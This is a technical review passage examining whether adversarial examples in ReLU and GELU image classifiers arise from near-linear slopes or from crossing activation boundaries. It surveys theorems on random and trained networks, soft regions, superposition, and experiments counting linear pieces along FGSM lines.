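As in the previous section, Dⱼ records which units in layer j are on. Bⱼ(y) is the product of the matrices from the input up to layer j's ReLUs, evaluated at y, and Aⱼ(x) is the product from those ReLUs to the output, evaluated at x. The middle factor is zero for every unit in the same state at both inputs, so only units that switch contribute.

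The size of each term depends on the narrowest layer before layer j, which limits how many dimensions the disturbance can occupy at layer j. If layer j isn't much wider than this bottleneck, only a small share of its units can switch, and any small set of units accounts for little of the length of the random vector Aⱼ(x). If layer j is much wider, Bartlett and colleagues adapt the argument for a single hidden layer. In both cases the term is small compared with the slope.

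The cascade described in the previous section therefore doesn't build up in these networks. A disturbance in one layer switches units in the next, but the effect is too weak to change the slope much. However, the theorem requires layers of broadly comparable widths. The step is again of order 1/√n relative to the input, but the constant in front grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that when a random network has n inputs, at least n³ layers and a suitably large width, its output is very probably almost the same for all input vectors of length 1. Each random layer makes the hidden vectors for different inputs more alike, until the outputs barely differ. With 3,072 inputs this would take 29 billion layers, so the result describes no real network. But it shows, in an extreme case, that counting crossings can misjudge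 robustness. Two input vectors at right angles to each other differ in the state of about half the first layer's units, an enormous number at the required width, yet the network's output is almost the same for both.

*Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) showed that in wide random networks without biases, an attacker cannot find a much steeper region by crossing boundaries. For attacks measured in the Euclidean or the maximum norm, the steepest slope anywhere in the input space is larger than that of a random linear function by a factor of order √(ln(eL)), where L is the number of hidden layers. For 100 layers, that expression is only 2.4. With biases, the paper's upper bound grows faster, roughly like √L.

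Other work has shown that more kinds of random networks have nearby adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) allows activations other than ReLU and drops the width condition. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth, using an argument that doesn't require the network to be nearly linear.

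The argument is simplest for activations such as tanh, where reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Daniely considers all the rotated versions of an input. By symmetry, the network gives a positive score to half of them and a negative score to the other half. In high dimensions, any set that contains half the rotations comes very close to almost all the others, so a typical input has a neighbour with the opposite sign. The proof holds whether the score changes linearly or through thousands of kinks, so it doesn't support the linear explanation over the crossing view. Its bound also depends on the number of channels at each position of the input, and the three channels of a colour photograph are too few for the bound to be useful.

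### What survives training

All of these theorems concern networks before training, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour.

In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) took a first step beyond random weights. They studied lazy training, in which a very wide network learns its task while its weights stay close to their random initial values. They showed that such networks can generalise well and still be vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step. The result applies to ordinary training only to the extent that it is lazy, and when networks learn useful features, their weights usually move further from their initial values.

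Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, put no such limit on how far the weights move, but assume that all the data lie in a linear subspace of the input space, as they would if the same pixels were zero in every image. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training images, so the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

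The gradient's component outside the subspace therefore stays large. If k of the N units are on and q of the n dimensions lie outside the data, the component's length is very probably at least √(kq/(2Nn)). With half the units on and half the dimensions unused, this bound is about 0.35. Typical inputs have length √n, while the scores of the least confidently classified training points grow only logarithmically with n, because training effectively stops once these points are classified well enough. A push out of the subspace that is small compared with the input's length should then be enough to change the label.

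A large slope doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the slope might fall before the score changes sign. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed an attack. For an input with a positive score, it increases the inputs to the units that lower the score, without increasing the inputs to the units that raise it. The proof counts only the decrease in score from score-lowering units that were already on. Other units may switch on or off, but the guarantee doesn't depend on them. As in the random network, the attack direction is the same for every input, and only the required length varies.

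This is the best theoretical evidence that attacks on trained networks need no crossings, but the setting is narrow. In it, training changes only the first layer. The attack theorem also requires at least 32(N − 1) log(N²n) unused dimensions, which for 3,072 inputs allows at most eight hidden units. The bound on the slope has no such restriction. Real images also only roughly fit the assumption that some dimensions are unused. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions hold 95% of the variance. The other dimensions hold the rest, so training has some effect on the weights there.

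If leftover random weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks that started with smaller first-layer weights, on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions and on artificial data. PGD then needed larger changes to fool the networks, but the smaller weights made almost no difference when the changes had to stay within the data subspace. This fits the linear explanation but doesn't rule out the crossing view, because smaller weights in directions outside the subspace also move the activation boundaries further away in those directions.

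### Networks with no sharp boundaries

Many modern networks don't use ReLUs. Transformers usually use the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), which multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The result is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to z for large positive ones, with a smooth bend in between. A GELU network has no kinks, so it has no activation boundaries and no linear regions. If attackers can still fool it, sharp boundaries aren't necessary for adversarial examples.

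There is a proof for random networks. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem has a second version for smooth activations, which covers GELU and doesn't need more hidden units than inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a similar result for convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers. It shows that within the distance an attacker needs, the slope changes by at most a third of a lower bound on its starting length, and that a single gradient step then changes the label with probability at least 0.95.

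Daniely and Mehalel's theorem requires an activation function whose slope changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU. GELU meets all the conditions. Its first and second derivatives are bounded, and its value at zero is zero. The theorem also requires that the slopes at z and −z not both be close to zero, and GELU satisfies this because its slopes at those two points always add up to 1. As in Daniely's earlier theorem, the input must have many channels at each position, so the theorem doesn't apply well to photographs.

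Trained transformers are also easy to attack. In the experiment by Fahradyan and colleagues described in the previous section, a small image transformer changed about 60% of its predictions under attack before the researchers zeroed any of its activations. Image transformers normally use GELU, so sharp boundaries probably did not make this one vulnerable.

### Soft regions

A defender of the crossing view could reply that smooth networks have regions too, but with blurred edges. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, make this idea precise, although they don't discuss adversarial examples. In their account, a ReLU outputs the larger of two linear functions, 0 and z. If the unit instead averages the two, weighting each by the probability that the input belongs to its region, the output becomes z·sigmoid(z), a smooth curve much like GELU.

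Balestriero and Baraniuk add a parameter β that controls how firm the choice is. The unit becomes a ReLU as β approaches 1 and linear as β approaches 0. Values in between give swish, an existing activation. GELU isn't one of their examples, but its factor Φ(z) is close to sigmoid(1.7z), which corresponds to β ≈ 0.63. The factor that multiplies z, here called the gate, acts as a soft on/off state. A unit crosses its soft boundary when its gate moves from near 0 to near 1, or back.

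One way to test the reply is to soften a ReLU network and repeat the attack. Take the worked example from the first section,

f(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.2) − 6·ReLU(x₂ − 0.1)

and replace both ReLUs with GELUs. Lower the constant from 1 to 0.495, so that f is again 0.4 at the input (0.5, 0). The same change as before, (0.1, 0.2), now takes f to about −0.35, so the attack still works. But in the ReLU network the starting slope supplied a quarter of the drop, and in the GELU network it supplies 86%. The second unit, which switched from off to on in the ReLU network, moves its gate only from 0.46 to 0.54. By any reasonable standard it has not crossed a soft boundary.

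Attacks on large random networks also need almost no crossings. In a network with 3,072 inputs, an attack of length 1 moves a typical unit's input by about 0.018, while taking a GELU's gate from 0.1 to 0.9 requires a rise of about 2.6. Practically no unit crosses its soft boundary, and the slope is steady enough for the attack to succeed.

The reply could still hold for trained networks. If a GELU's input moves by much more than the width of the bend, the unit behaves almost like a ReLU, and a soft crossing can change the slope as much as a sharp one. One could test this by recording how far each gate moves during successful attacks on a trained GELU network and comparing that with how far it moves under harmless changes of the same length.

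Soft crossings are hard to count because almost any change to the input moves every gate a little. If every movement counts, attacks and harmless changes get the same score, which is the number of units. If only large movements count, the result depends on the threshold. Weighting each movement by its effect on the slope avoids both problems, but the total then measures how much the slope changes instead of counting crossings.

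## The view that crossing counts stand in for something else

Crossings are easy to count in a ReLU network, but the count may be the wrong thing to measure. If steep networks tend to have many boundaries near their data, and are vulnerable because they are steep, then crossings would correlate with vulnerability without causing it. Removing boundaries would then help only if it also made the network less steep.

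### The same function with a different count

In the worked example from the first section,

f(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.2) − 6·ReLU(x₂ − 0.1)

crossing the second unit's boundary supplied three quarters of the attack's effect. Now replace that unit with a thousand copies, each with a thousandth of its output weight, and spread their thresholds evenly from 0.09 to 0.11. When x₂ is below 0.09, all the copies are off. When x₂ is above 0.11, they are all on and add up to the original unit. In between, the two functions differ by at most 0.015. The attack still takes f from 0.4 to −0.4, but it crosses a thousand boundaries instead of one.

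Adding four units can change the crossing count without changing the function the network computes. The pair ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) from the first section has no kink, so adding one such pair and subtracting another with a different threshold leaves only a constant, which the next layer's bias can cancel. The network now has two more surfaces where units switch, but the output has no kink at either.

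Each boundary in the thousand copies changes the slope by 0.006, so each is a real boundary between linear regions. The copies therefore don't rely on exact cancellation, which Hanin and Rolnick showed almost never happens with randomly drawn weights. The total slope change is 6 in both networks, so a measure that weights each crossing by its slope change would be the same for both, while a plain count makes one look a thousand times worse.

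### Counts in trained networks

These examples are contrived, and training might not produce so much redundancy. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, suspected that it does, because engineers can often shrink a trained network considerably without losing much performance. They compared the number of regions along a path with a measure they call absolute deviation. To compute it, they draw a straight line between the network's outputs at the two ends of the path and add up how far the real output strays from that line:

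∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx

Here a(x) is the value on the straight line. The absolute deviation is zero if the output changes at a constant rate, no matter how many boundaries the path crosses.

They used 1,024 closed paths, each linking eight copies of a training image shifted by a few pixels around a circle. The networks were two convolutional image classifiers, VGG8 and ResNet18. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG8 was also trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The rank correlation between region count and absolute deviation ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and training. A value of 1 would mean that the two measures put the paths in the same order.

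Gamba and colleagues also gave some training images wrong labels, which forces a network to learn a more irregular function. With 20% of the labels wrong, absolute deviation was higher than with clean labels on almost every path in both networks. The region count was higher on 95% of paths in ResNet18 but on almost none in VGG8.

They then trained wider and wider versions of ResNet18 with 20% of the labels wrong. The region count rose with every increase in width, but absolute deviation peaked at the width where the network could just fit all the training labels, then fell along with the test error. Beyond that width, neighbouring regions computed increasingly similar functions.

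This is good evidence that one network can have more regions than another without being more nonlinear. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the paths connect shifted photographs rather than images and their adversarial copies. Absolute deviation also doesn't measure vulnerability, since it is zero for logistic regression, which is very easy to fool. The result matters less when comparing an attack with a harmless change on the same network, because both pass through the same redundant units.

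### Why an attack would cross more boundaries anyway

Even within one network, an attack can cross more boundaries than a random change without the crossings doing any work. Write a unit's input as z(x) − b, where b is its threshold, so that the unit is on when z(x) exceeds b. A short step d changes z(x) by about ∇z(x)·d. The unit switches if b lies between the old value and the new one. If we treat b as uncertain, with probability density ρ at the current value z(x), the chance of a switch is about |∇z(x)·d| ρ(z(x)). Adding up over all units gives the expected crossing count:

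E[K] ≈ Σ |∇z(x)·d| ρ(z(x))

This formula depends only on how far the step moves each unit and how likely that unit's threshold is to be nearby. It does not include the network's output.

As the second section explained, a random step hardly changes most units' pre-activations, while an attack follows a combination of the units' gradients. This makes |∇z·d| larger for those units, so the attack switches more of them.

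We can calculate this effect for the random network with one hidden layer from the previous section. If it has as many hidden units as inputs, a short step along the gradient crosses about 43% more boundaries than a random step of the same length. The excess comes entirely from units that are on at the start, because only their weights appear in the gradient. In a much wider network, each unit contributes so little to the gradient that the excess almost vanishes. With 3,072 inputs and 200,000 hidden units, it is below 1%.

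Most crossings in this network hinder the attack, about four in five when there are equal numbers of inputs and hidden units. If a unit is on and raises the score, the attack pushes the unit's input down, but once the unit switches off, pushing further no longer lowers the score. If a unit is on and lowers the score, the attack pushes its input up, away from the threshold. A researcher comparing the gradient step with random steps would find that the gradient step causes more crossings, but the attack succeeds despite them.

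The calculation doesn't settle the question for trained networks. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can find boundaries beyond which the score falls faster. In a deep network, a unit's effect on the output can also change along the path. But the formula supports comparing an attack with its own reverse. It gives the same expected count for d and −d, so a higher count for the attack would mean that boundaries are denser on the side the attacker moves towards.

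### Local complexity and mean slope

The size of ∇z also links crossing counts to steepness when we compare whole networks. If a network's units respond strongly to the input, their thresholds are easier to cross, and the output usually responds strongly too. Patel and Montúfar (2025) proved a theorem about this connection in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*.

They first add independent Gaussian noise to every bias, which shifts the activation boundaries slightly at random. They then take a small ball around an input x and divide the expected amount of boundary inside it by the ball's volume. The amount of boundary is the number of kinks with one input variable, a length with two, and an area with three. The limit as the ball shrinks is a density at x, and local complexity (LC) is the average of that density over the data. Fahradyan and colleagues used a different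 measure, which counts the units that switch within a small frame of points.

Patel and Montúfar's Theorem 2 gives a formula for it:

LC ≈ Σ E[ ‖∇z(x)‖ ρ(z(x)) 1(x) ]

The sum runs over all units, and the expectation is over the data and the noise. The factor 1(x) is 1 if the unit has an open route to the output at x, and 0 otherwise. The formula matches the one for expected crossings, except that it uses the length of ∇z instead of the product of ∇z with a particular step d. Local complexity is therefore proportional to the number of boundaries a short step in a random direction would cross.

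For a single unit v·ReLU(wx − β), the density at x is |w|ρ(wx). This doesn't depend on the output weight v, so a unit that hardly affects the output counts as much as an important one. Local complexity therefore has the same weakness as the crossing count. Splitting a unit into a thousand copies raises its contribution about a thousandfold.

Theorem 7 relates local complexity to total variation, TV, which here means the average length of the network's slope over the data:

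TV · (L·c / max C) − corrections ≤ LC

L is the number of layers, and c is a constant that depends on the noise in the biases. The Lipschitz constant C of a layer is the largest factor by which the layers after it can stretch a difference between two inputs. The theorem uses the largest C of any layer.

For each layer, the proof bounds the slope of the output at x by C times the sum of the lengths ‖∇z(x)‖ over the layer's units. Adding these bounds over all the layers shows that L·TV is at most the largest C times the sum of the average gradient lengths of all units. By Theorem 2, large unit gradients mean high local complexity, unless the units are far from their thresholds or have no open route to the output. The corrections account for those exceptions.

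So a steep network must have many boundaries near its data, unless the steepness comes from its later layers. The theorem needs the constants C because multiplying the output weights by ten makes the slope ten times steeper without moving any boundaries. Doing so also makes every C ten times as large, so the bound stays the same.

The theorem makes it less surprising that vulnerable networks have high crossing counts, since a steep slope could produce both the vulnerability and the high counts. But the redundancy argument shows that a network can have many boundaries and a gentle slope, so a high count doesn't imply a steep slope. The bound also guarantees nothing for a network whose units all stay on and far from their thresholds, because the corrections cancel it out. Such a network behaves like logistic regression, with no boundaries nearby and a slope that may be steep.

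### From a small slope to robustness

Patel and Montúfar can connect mean slope directly to adversarial examples only for networks with a single input variable. Take a point whose score is above γ, where a negative score means the other class. Let c_ε be the lowest density of the data within distance ε of that point. If

TV ≤ c_ε γ

then there is no adversarial example within distance ε. To reach a negative score, f would have to fall by more than γ inside that interval. Its slope, added up over the interval, would then exceed γ. Since the data density is at least c_ε throughout, TV would exceed c_ε γ, which contradicts the condition.

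The condition is hard to meet. If the classifier gives some points a score of γ and others −γ, the score has to change by 2γ between them, and this change also counts towards TV. The condition can therefore hold only if, somewhere along that change, the data are less than half as dense as they are around the point we want to protect.

The argument fails when the network has many inputs. The attacker needs only one steep path, and that path adds almost nothing to the average slope if it is so narrow that hardly any data lie near it. For this case, Patel and Montúfar offer a weaker argument, that small gradients make it harder for attacks such as PGD to find adversarial examples. This could be gradient masking, where a network appears robust only because its gradients mislead the attack.

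They also acknowledge that mean slope doesn't always follow local complexity. In their small MNIST networks, robustness rose late in training as local complexity fell, but at the standard initial weight scale the mean slope sometimes rose. They attribute this to growing Lipschitz constants, which they could estimate only crudely, by multiplying weight matrices as if every unit were on.

This is some evidence against the view that crossing counts merely stand in for the slope, since robustness varied with the region boundaries and not with the mean slope. But raw slope may be the wrong comparison. If the scores grow during training, the slope can rise while the distance to the decision boundary also grows. The ratio of score to slope would be fairer.

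### Features that are predictive but fragile

Other explanations don't involve linear regions. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks learn patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. A faint texture might be a good clue to the class even though people never notice it. On this view, an attacker fools the network by altering such clues.

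Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe a result from that work. Suppose we alter a photograph of a dog until a network classifies it as a cat, and then label it "cat". A person would say the label is wrong, but a network trained on images like this can classify unaltered photographs correctly, so the altered images must contain information useful for that task.

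The result counts against the version of the crossing view in which attacks only exploit accidents in where one network's boundaries lie. If that were true, training another network on the altered images should not help it classify real photographs. But crossings could still be part of how the network responds to a fragile feature. A unit might detect the texture and switch on when it becomes strong enough, or the texture might contribute to the score through units that stay on throughout, and the explanation in terms of features is compatible with both.

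### Features that share directions

Superposition, the overlap between features that Black and colleagues described, suggests another cause of adversarial vulnerability. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so raising one feature also affects the readings of others, which is called interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable even without activation boundaries.

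In a small example, there are four classes, each with one input that measures the evidence for it, and the correct class is the one with the largest input. The network has only two hidden dimensions for the four inputs, so it puts classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions on one axis and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions on the other. The four scores are then x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄, x₃ − x₁ and x₄ − x₂.

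For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), class 1 scores 0.5 and class 2 scores 0.4, so the network picks class 1. The attacker adds (−0.03, 0.03, 0.03, −0.03). Class 1 now scores 0.44 and class 2 scores 0.46, so the network picks class 2. But the correct class is still 1, because the first input, 0.57, is still larger than the second, 0.53. Half the effect comes from the third and fourth inputs, which should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2. The attack crosses no activation boundary, because the whole network is linear.

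Stevinson and colleagues trained linear networks on a larger version of this task. They derived the best attack from the arrangement of the features and compared it with the attacks that PGD found. The derived and PGD attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network could keep the features at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

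The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and measured how each attack affected the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted these effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

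However, an attack that follows the gradient tends to move the hidden vector from the original class's direction towards the target's, and this alone affects any other class that overlaps with those directions. The correlation is therefore better evidence about the shape of the attacks than about why they are easy to find. The side effects were also calculated from the slope at the original image, so they leave out anything that crossings add. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

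### Thresholds that hold interference back

Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them with ReLUs. They measured vulnerability by how much an attack increased the reconstruction error. When they made the features rarer in the training data, the network packed more of them into the same space, and vulnerability generally rose. Adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data, reduced the packing.

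In this network, crossings are part of how interference causes errors. The network learns negative biases that keep a feature's output at zero when interference is weak. Suppose one feature has a bias of −0.1, and thirty other features each overlap with it by 0.1. Raising each of the thirty by 0.04 adds 0.12 to the input of that feature's output unit, so the unit crosses its threshold and outputs 0.02. If the input had stayed below the threshold, the attack would not have changed this output.

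But the threshold also reduces the output error. Replacing the unit with a linear one with no bias would remove the activation boundary, but it would let the full 0.12 through and make the error six times larger. Superposition is therefore compatible with the claim that attacks cross boundaries, but it gives no reason to expect that removing boundaries will help.

Gorton and Lewis studied a real image classifier, ResNet18, using sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activations down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for versions of ResNet18 with adversarial training than for versions without it. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that the robust versions have less superposition. But reconstruction accuracy is only a proxy for superposition, and they could not change superposition directly in ResNet18 to see whether robustness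 changed with it.

In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. These are the autoencoder's features, and a feature becoming active doesn't mean that a unit in the network has switched, so the jump under PGD doesn't confirm the crossing view, even though it seems to fit. If FGSM fooled the network about as often as PGD did, that would mean an attack can succeed without activating many extra features.

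### Opposite predictions about weight decay

The local complexity and superposition accounts suggest opposite effects on robustness from weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Patel and Montúfar found that more weight decay generally went with lower local complexity, which they link to greater robustness. They also proved that networks with low-dimensional internal representations have lower local complexity. Stevinson and colleagues treat such representations as a risk, because they leave less room to keep features separate.

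In their vision transformers without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay cut the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6. The correlation between feature overlap and the attacks' side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They warn that ordinary weight decay may make networks more vulnerable, but the correlation doesn't show that the attacks became more successful. A direct test would be to train one set of ReLU networks with increasing weight decay and measure local complexity, feature overlap, the ratio of score to slope, and accuracy under AutoAttack. If robustness and local complexity both fell, having fewer boundaries near the data would not be enough to protect a network.

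## Do attacks cross more boundaries than other changes of the same size?

FGSM attacks usually cross more boundaries than random changes of the same size. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur used their ExactLine algorithm to count the linear pieces on the line between an image and its FGSM-altered copy, then did the same for a random change of equal size. In normally trained networks, the FGSM line typically had 36% more pieces on MNIST and 78% more on CIFAR-10.

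### Finding every crossing on a line

Comparing the activation patterns at the two ends of a line can undercount the crossings, because a unit in a deep layer can switch on and then off again along the way. The number of units whose states differ is the Hamming distance between the patterns. In *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Jamil, King and colleagues (2022) point out that this distance is only a lower bound on the number of steps from one region to the other. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) treats the distance as an approximation to the smallest number of steps.

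Sampling points along the line can also miss changes in the network's output. Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine on a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. It found a stretch where the network advised a strong left turn, surrounded by advice to turn weakly left, which evenly spaced samples had missed.

ExactLine works through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer turns a straight line into another straight line, so it adds no breaks. At a ReLU layer, suppose a unit's input is q at the start of the line and r at the end. The input changes at a constant rate, so it passes through zero at the fraction

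α = −q / (r − q)

of the way along. If α lies between 0 and 1, the unit switches there. Sorting these fractions for all the units in the layer gives the pieces on which the layer is linear. On each piece, the inputs to the next layer again follow a straight line, so the algorithm can repeat the calculation for that piece alone.

For example, in the small cascade network from the second section, the first unit is a = ReLU(x − 0.1), and one of the three units after it is ReLU(10a − 0.2). As x goes from 0 to 0.2, the first unit's input goes from −0.1 to 0.1, so it switches halfway, at x = 0.1. Between x = 0.1 and x = 0.2, a rises from 0 to 0.1 and the later unit's input rises from −0.2 to 0.8. The later unit therefore switches at α = 0.2, a fifth of the way through this interval, at x = 0.12.

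In the worst case, the number of linear pieces along a line grows like dˡ for l ReLU layers with d units each. In practice, most units don't switch along a given line, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each window and add their own boundaries.

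### FGSM against random directions

For each line, Sotoudeh and Thakur divided the number of linear pieces by the line's length to get a density. For one photograph of a bird, the density was 213 in the FGSM direction and 129 in a random direction. The FGSM change made the network label the bird a cat, while the random change did not change the label.

The tested networks had either normal training or one of two kinds of robust training. PGD training is adversarial training with PGD attacks, and DiffAI trains a network on bounds that cover all the permitted changes to an image at once. The table gives the median ratio of FGSM density to random density, with the range of the middle half of the ratios in brackets.

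| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |

FGSM lines consistently had more pieces than random lines on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST about a quarter of the FGSM lines in the normal network had fewer. So in these networks, FGSM attacks usually cross more boundaries than random changes do.

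However, the ratio is a poor indicator of how vulnerable a network is. On CIFAR-10, it was slightly higher after PGD training than after normal training, although PGD training is meant to make networks harder to fool. If attacks worked because they crossed extra boundaries, we would expect PGD training to lower the ratio.

An excess of this size can also arise when crossings don't help the attacker. In the random network from the previous section with as many hidden units as inputs, a short gradient step crosses about 43% more boundaries than a random one, and most of those crossings hinder the attack. The excess is smaller than 43% on MNIST and larger on CIFAR-10, but the CIFAR-10 networks are deep, convolutional and trained, so the random network is only a rough guide to them.

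The random changes have the same length as the attacks but a much smaller effect on the output. On a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and equal-sized weights, a full FGSM step changes the score about 55 times as much as a step with random signs. If the ratio were roughly the same for the CIFAR-10 networks, random changes would cross about 30 times as many boundaries as FGSM for each unit of change in the score. The number of crossings differs by less than a factor of two between attacks and random changes, which is far too little to explain why only the attacks fool the network. A few important crossings could still explain it, but counting crossings doesn't identify them.

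A better baseline would change the output as much as the attack does, but without fooling the network. Reversing the attack, as the second section suggested, comes close, at least near the original image. Testing PGD would also help, since its adversarial examples may lie across a different number of boundaries.

### Does the slope stay the same?

The linear explanation can hold even if an image and its adversarial copy lie in different linear regions, as the second section explained. Sotoudeh and Thakur granted that a reasonably constant slope would be enough, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each later piece, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250%.

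This is better evidence than the crossing counts. In the wide random network from the third section, all the crossings together changed the slope by about 11% of its length. These trained networks therefore seem much less linear than the random networks for which researchers have proved the linear explanation.

But a large change in the slope can have little effect on the attack, because only the part of the slope along the attack direction matters. Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs and the entries of its starting gradient look like draws from a normal distribution. Adding a change in a random direction, 2.5 times as long as that gradient, typically alters the rate at which the score falls along the FGSM direction by only about 6%. FGSM matches the sign of every entry of the starting gradient, so the entries' contributions add up, while those of a random change mostly cancel.

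The slope changes in a trained network are unlikely to be random, so the real effect could be much larger than 6% in either direction. We can't determine its size or direction from the 250% figure alone.

Some of the difference may come from the loss function rather than the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is the gradient of the loss. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is minus the slope of the score times the probability of the wrong class. If that probability rises from 10% to 50% along the line, the loss gradient becomes five times as large, even in a linear network. Comparing slopes of the score would avoid this problem.

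Another experiment in the same paper suggests that most crossings matter little. It uses integrated gradients, a method that attributes a network's output to individual pixels by averaging the slope along a straight line, in this case from a black image to the photograph. The slope is constant on each linear piece of the line, so computing the average exactly takes one gradient per piece. For three CIFAR-10 networks, this took an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 gradients.

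On average, about 92, 92 and 223 evenly spaced gradients were enough to come within 5% of the exact answer, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. So one gradient could replace those of roughly 30 to 60 linear pieces. These lines are much longer than an attack, and a single gradient at the start would not have been enough. But the result fits Gamba and colleagues' finding that many neighbouring regions compute similar functions.

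### Fewer pieces after robust training

Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the densities of different networks along the same kind of line. On CIFAR-10, the normal network had a median of 3.4 times as many pieces as the DiffAI network, in both FGSM and random directions. On MNIST, the median was 3.1 times as many in FGSM directions and 2.5 times as many in random ones. For a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images, the ratio in FGSM directions was about 5 or more, which is why they say robust networks have up to five times fewer pieces.

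The results for PGD training are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the normal network had about 1.5 times as many pieces as the PGD-trained one. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network had more pieces, by about 14% in FGSM directions and 25% in random directions. The MNIST result weakens the paper's conclusion that adversarial training tends to make networks more linear.

The DiffAI results need not contradict the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A network with few linear pieces can still be hard to fool if its slope is gentle. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, whether robustness leads to fewer pieces, or whether a third factor causes both.

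### Where the nearest adversarial examples lie

FGSM isn't designed to find the shortest attack. Finding the nearest adversarial example is hard across the whole network, but much easier inside a single linear region, where the scores are linear and the region's faces are flat. With Euclidean distance, the problem within a region is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) presents an attack based on this. If the attack could check every region, it would find the nearest adversarial example exactly.

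The worked example from the first section has four regions. In the region containing the input (0.5, 0), the nearest adversarial point is (0.7, 0), which is 0.2 away. In the region where both units are on, the nearest is (0.55, 0.15), which is 0.16 away. Where only the second unit is on, the nearest is about (0.2, 0.27), which is 0.40 away. The fourth region has no adversarial points, because both units are off and f is 1 throughout. The shortest attack therefore goes to (0.55, 0.15) and crosses one boundary.

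The point (0.2, 0.27) lies on the activation boundary x₁ = 0.2. Croce and Hein found that the nearest adversarial point within a region typically lies on several activation boundaries at once. Many regions can meet at such a point, so there is no obvious one to check next. Their attack therefore picks random points near the best adversarial examples found so far and looks for the nearest adversarial point in each region that contains one of these random points. With their settings, it checks at most 1,531 regions per run, starting with the one that contains the original image.

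They first tested the region search on two small MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units. An exact solver found the smallest adversarial change for 50 test images, and the region search matched it on all 50 for both networks. The Carlini and Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method at the time, found changes that were on average 2.7% longer than the minimum in one network and 6.9% longer in the other. In the worst cases they were about 45% longer.

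In some cases, the nearest adversarial example was in the same region as the original image, so the shortest attack on a trained ReLU network sometimes crosses no boundary. This is probably rarer in larger networks, where the regions around images are smaller. In the MNIST network that Lee and colleagues measured, half of the test images were within 0.0006 of an activation boundary, which leaves little room for an attack to stay in the starting region.

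Croce and Hein then tested 18 larger networks with up to 10,240 hidden units. In 16 of them, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed changes that were on average 1.3% to 9% larger than those the region search found. Gradient-based attacks therefore missed some closer adversarial examples, but these were usually only slightly closer.

### When following the slope fails

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) uses a faster solver, which makes it possible to attack a network with 2.88 million units. This version of the attack starts from training images of other classes, moves from each one towards the image under attack until it reaches the decision boundary, and then checks 400 or 500 nearby regions.

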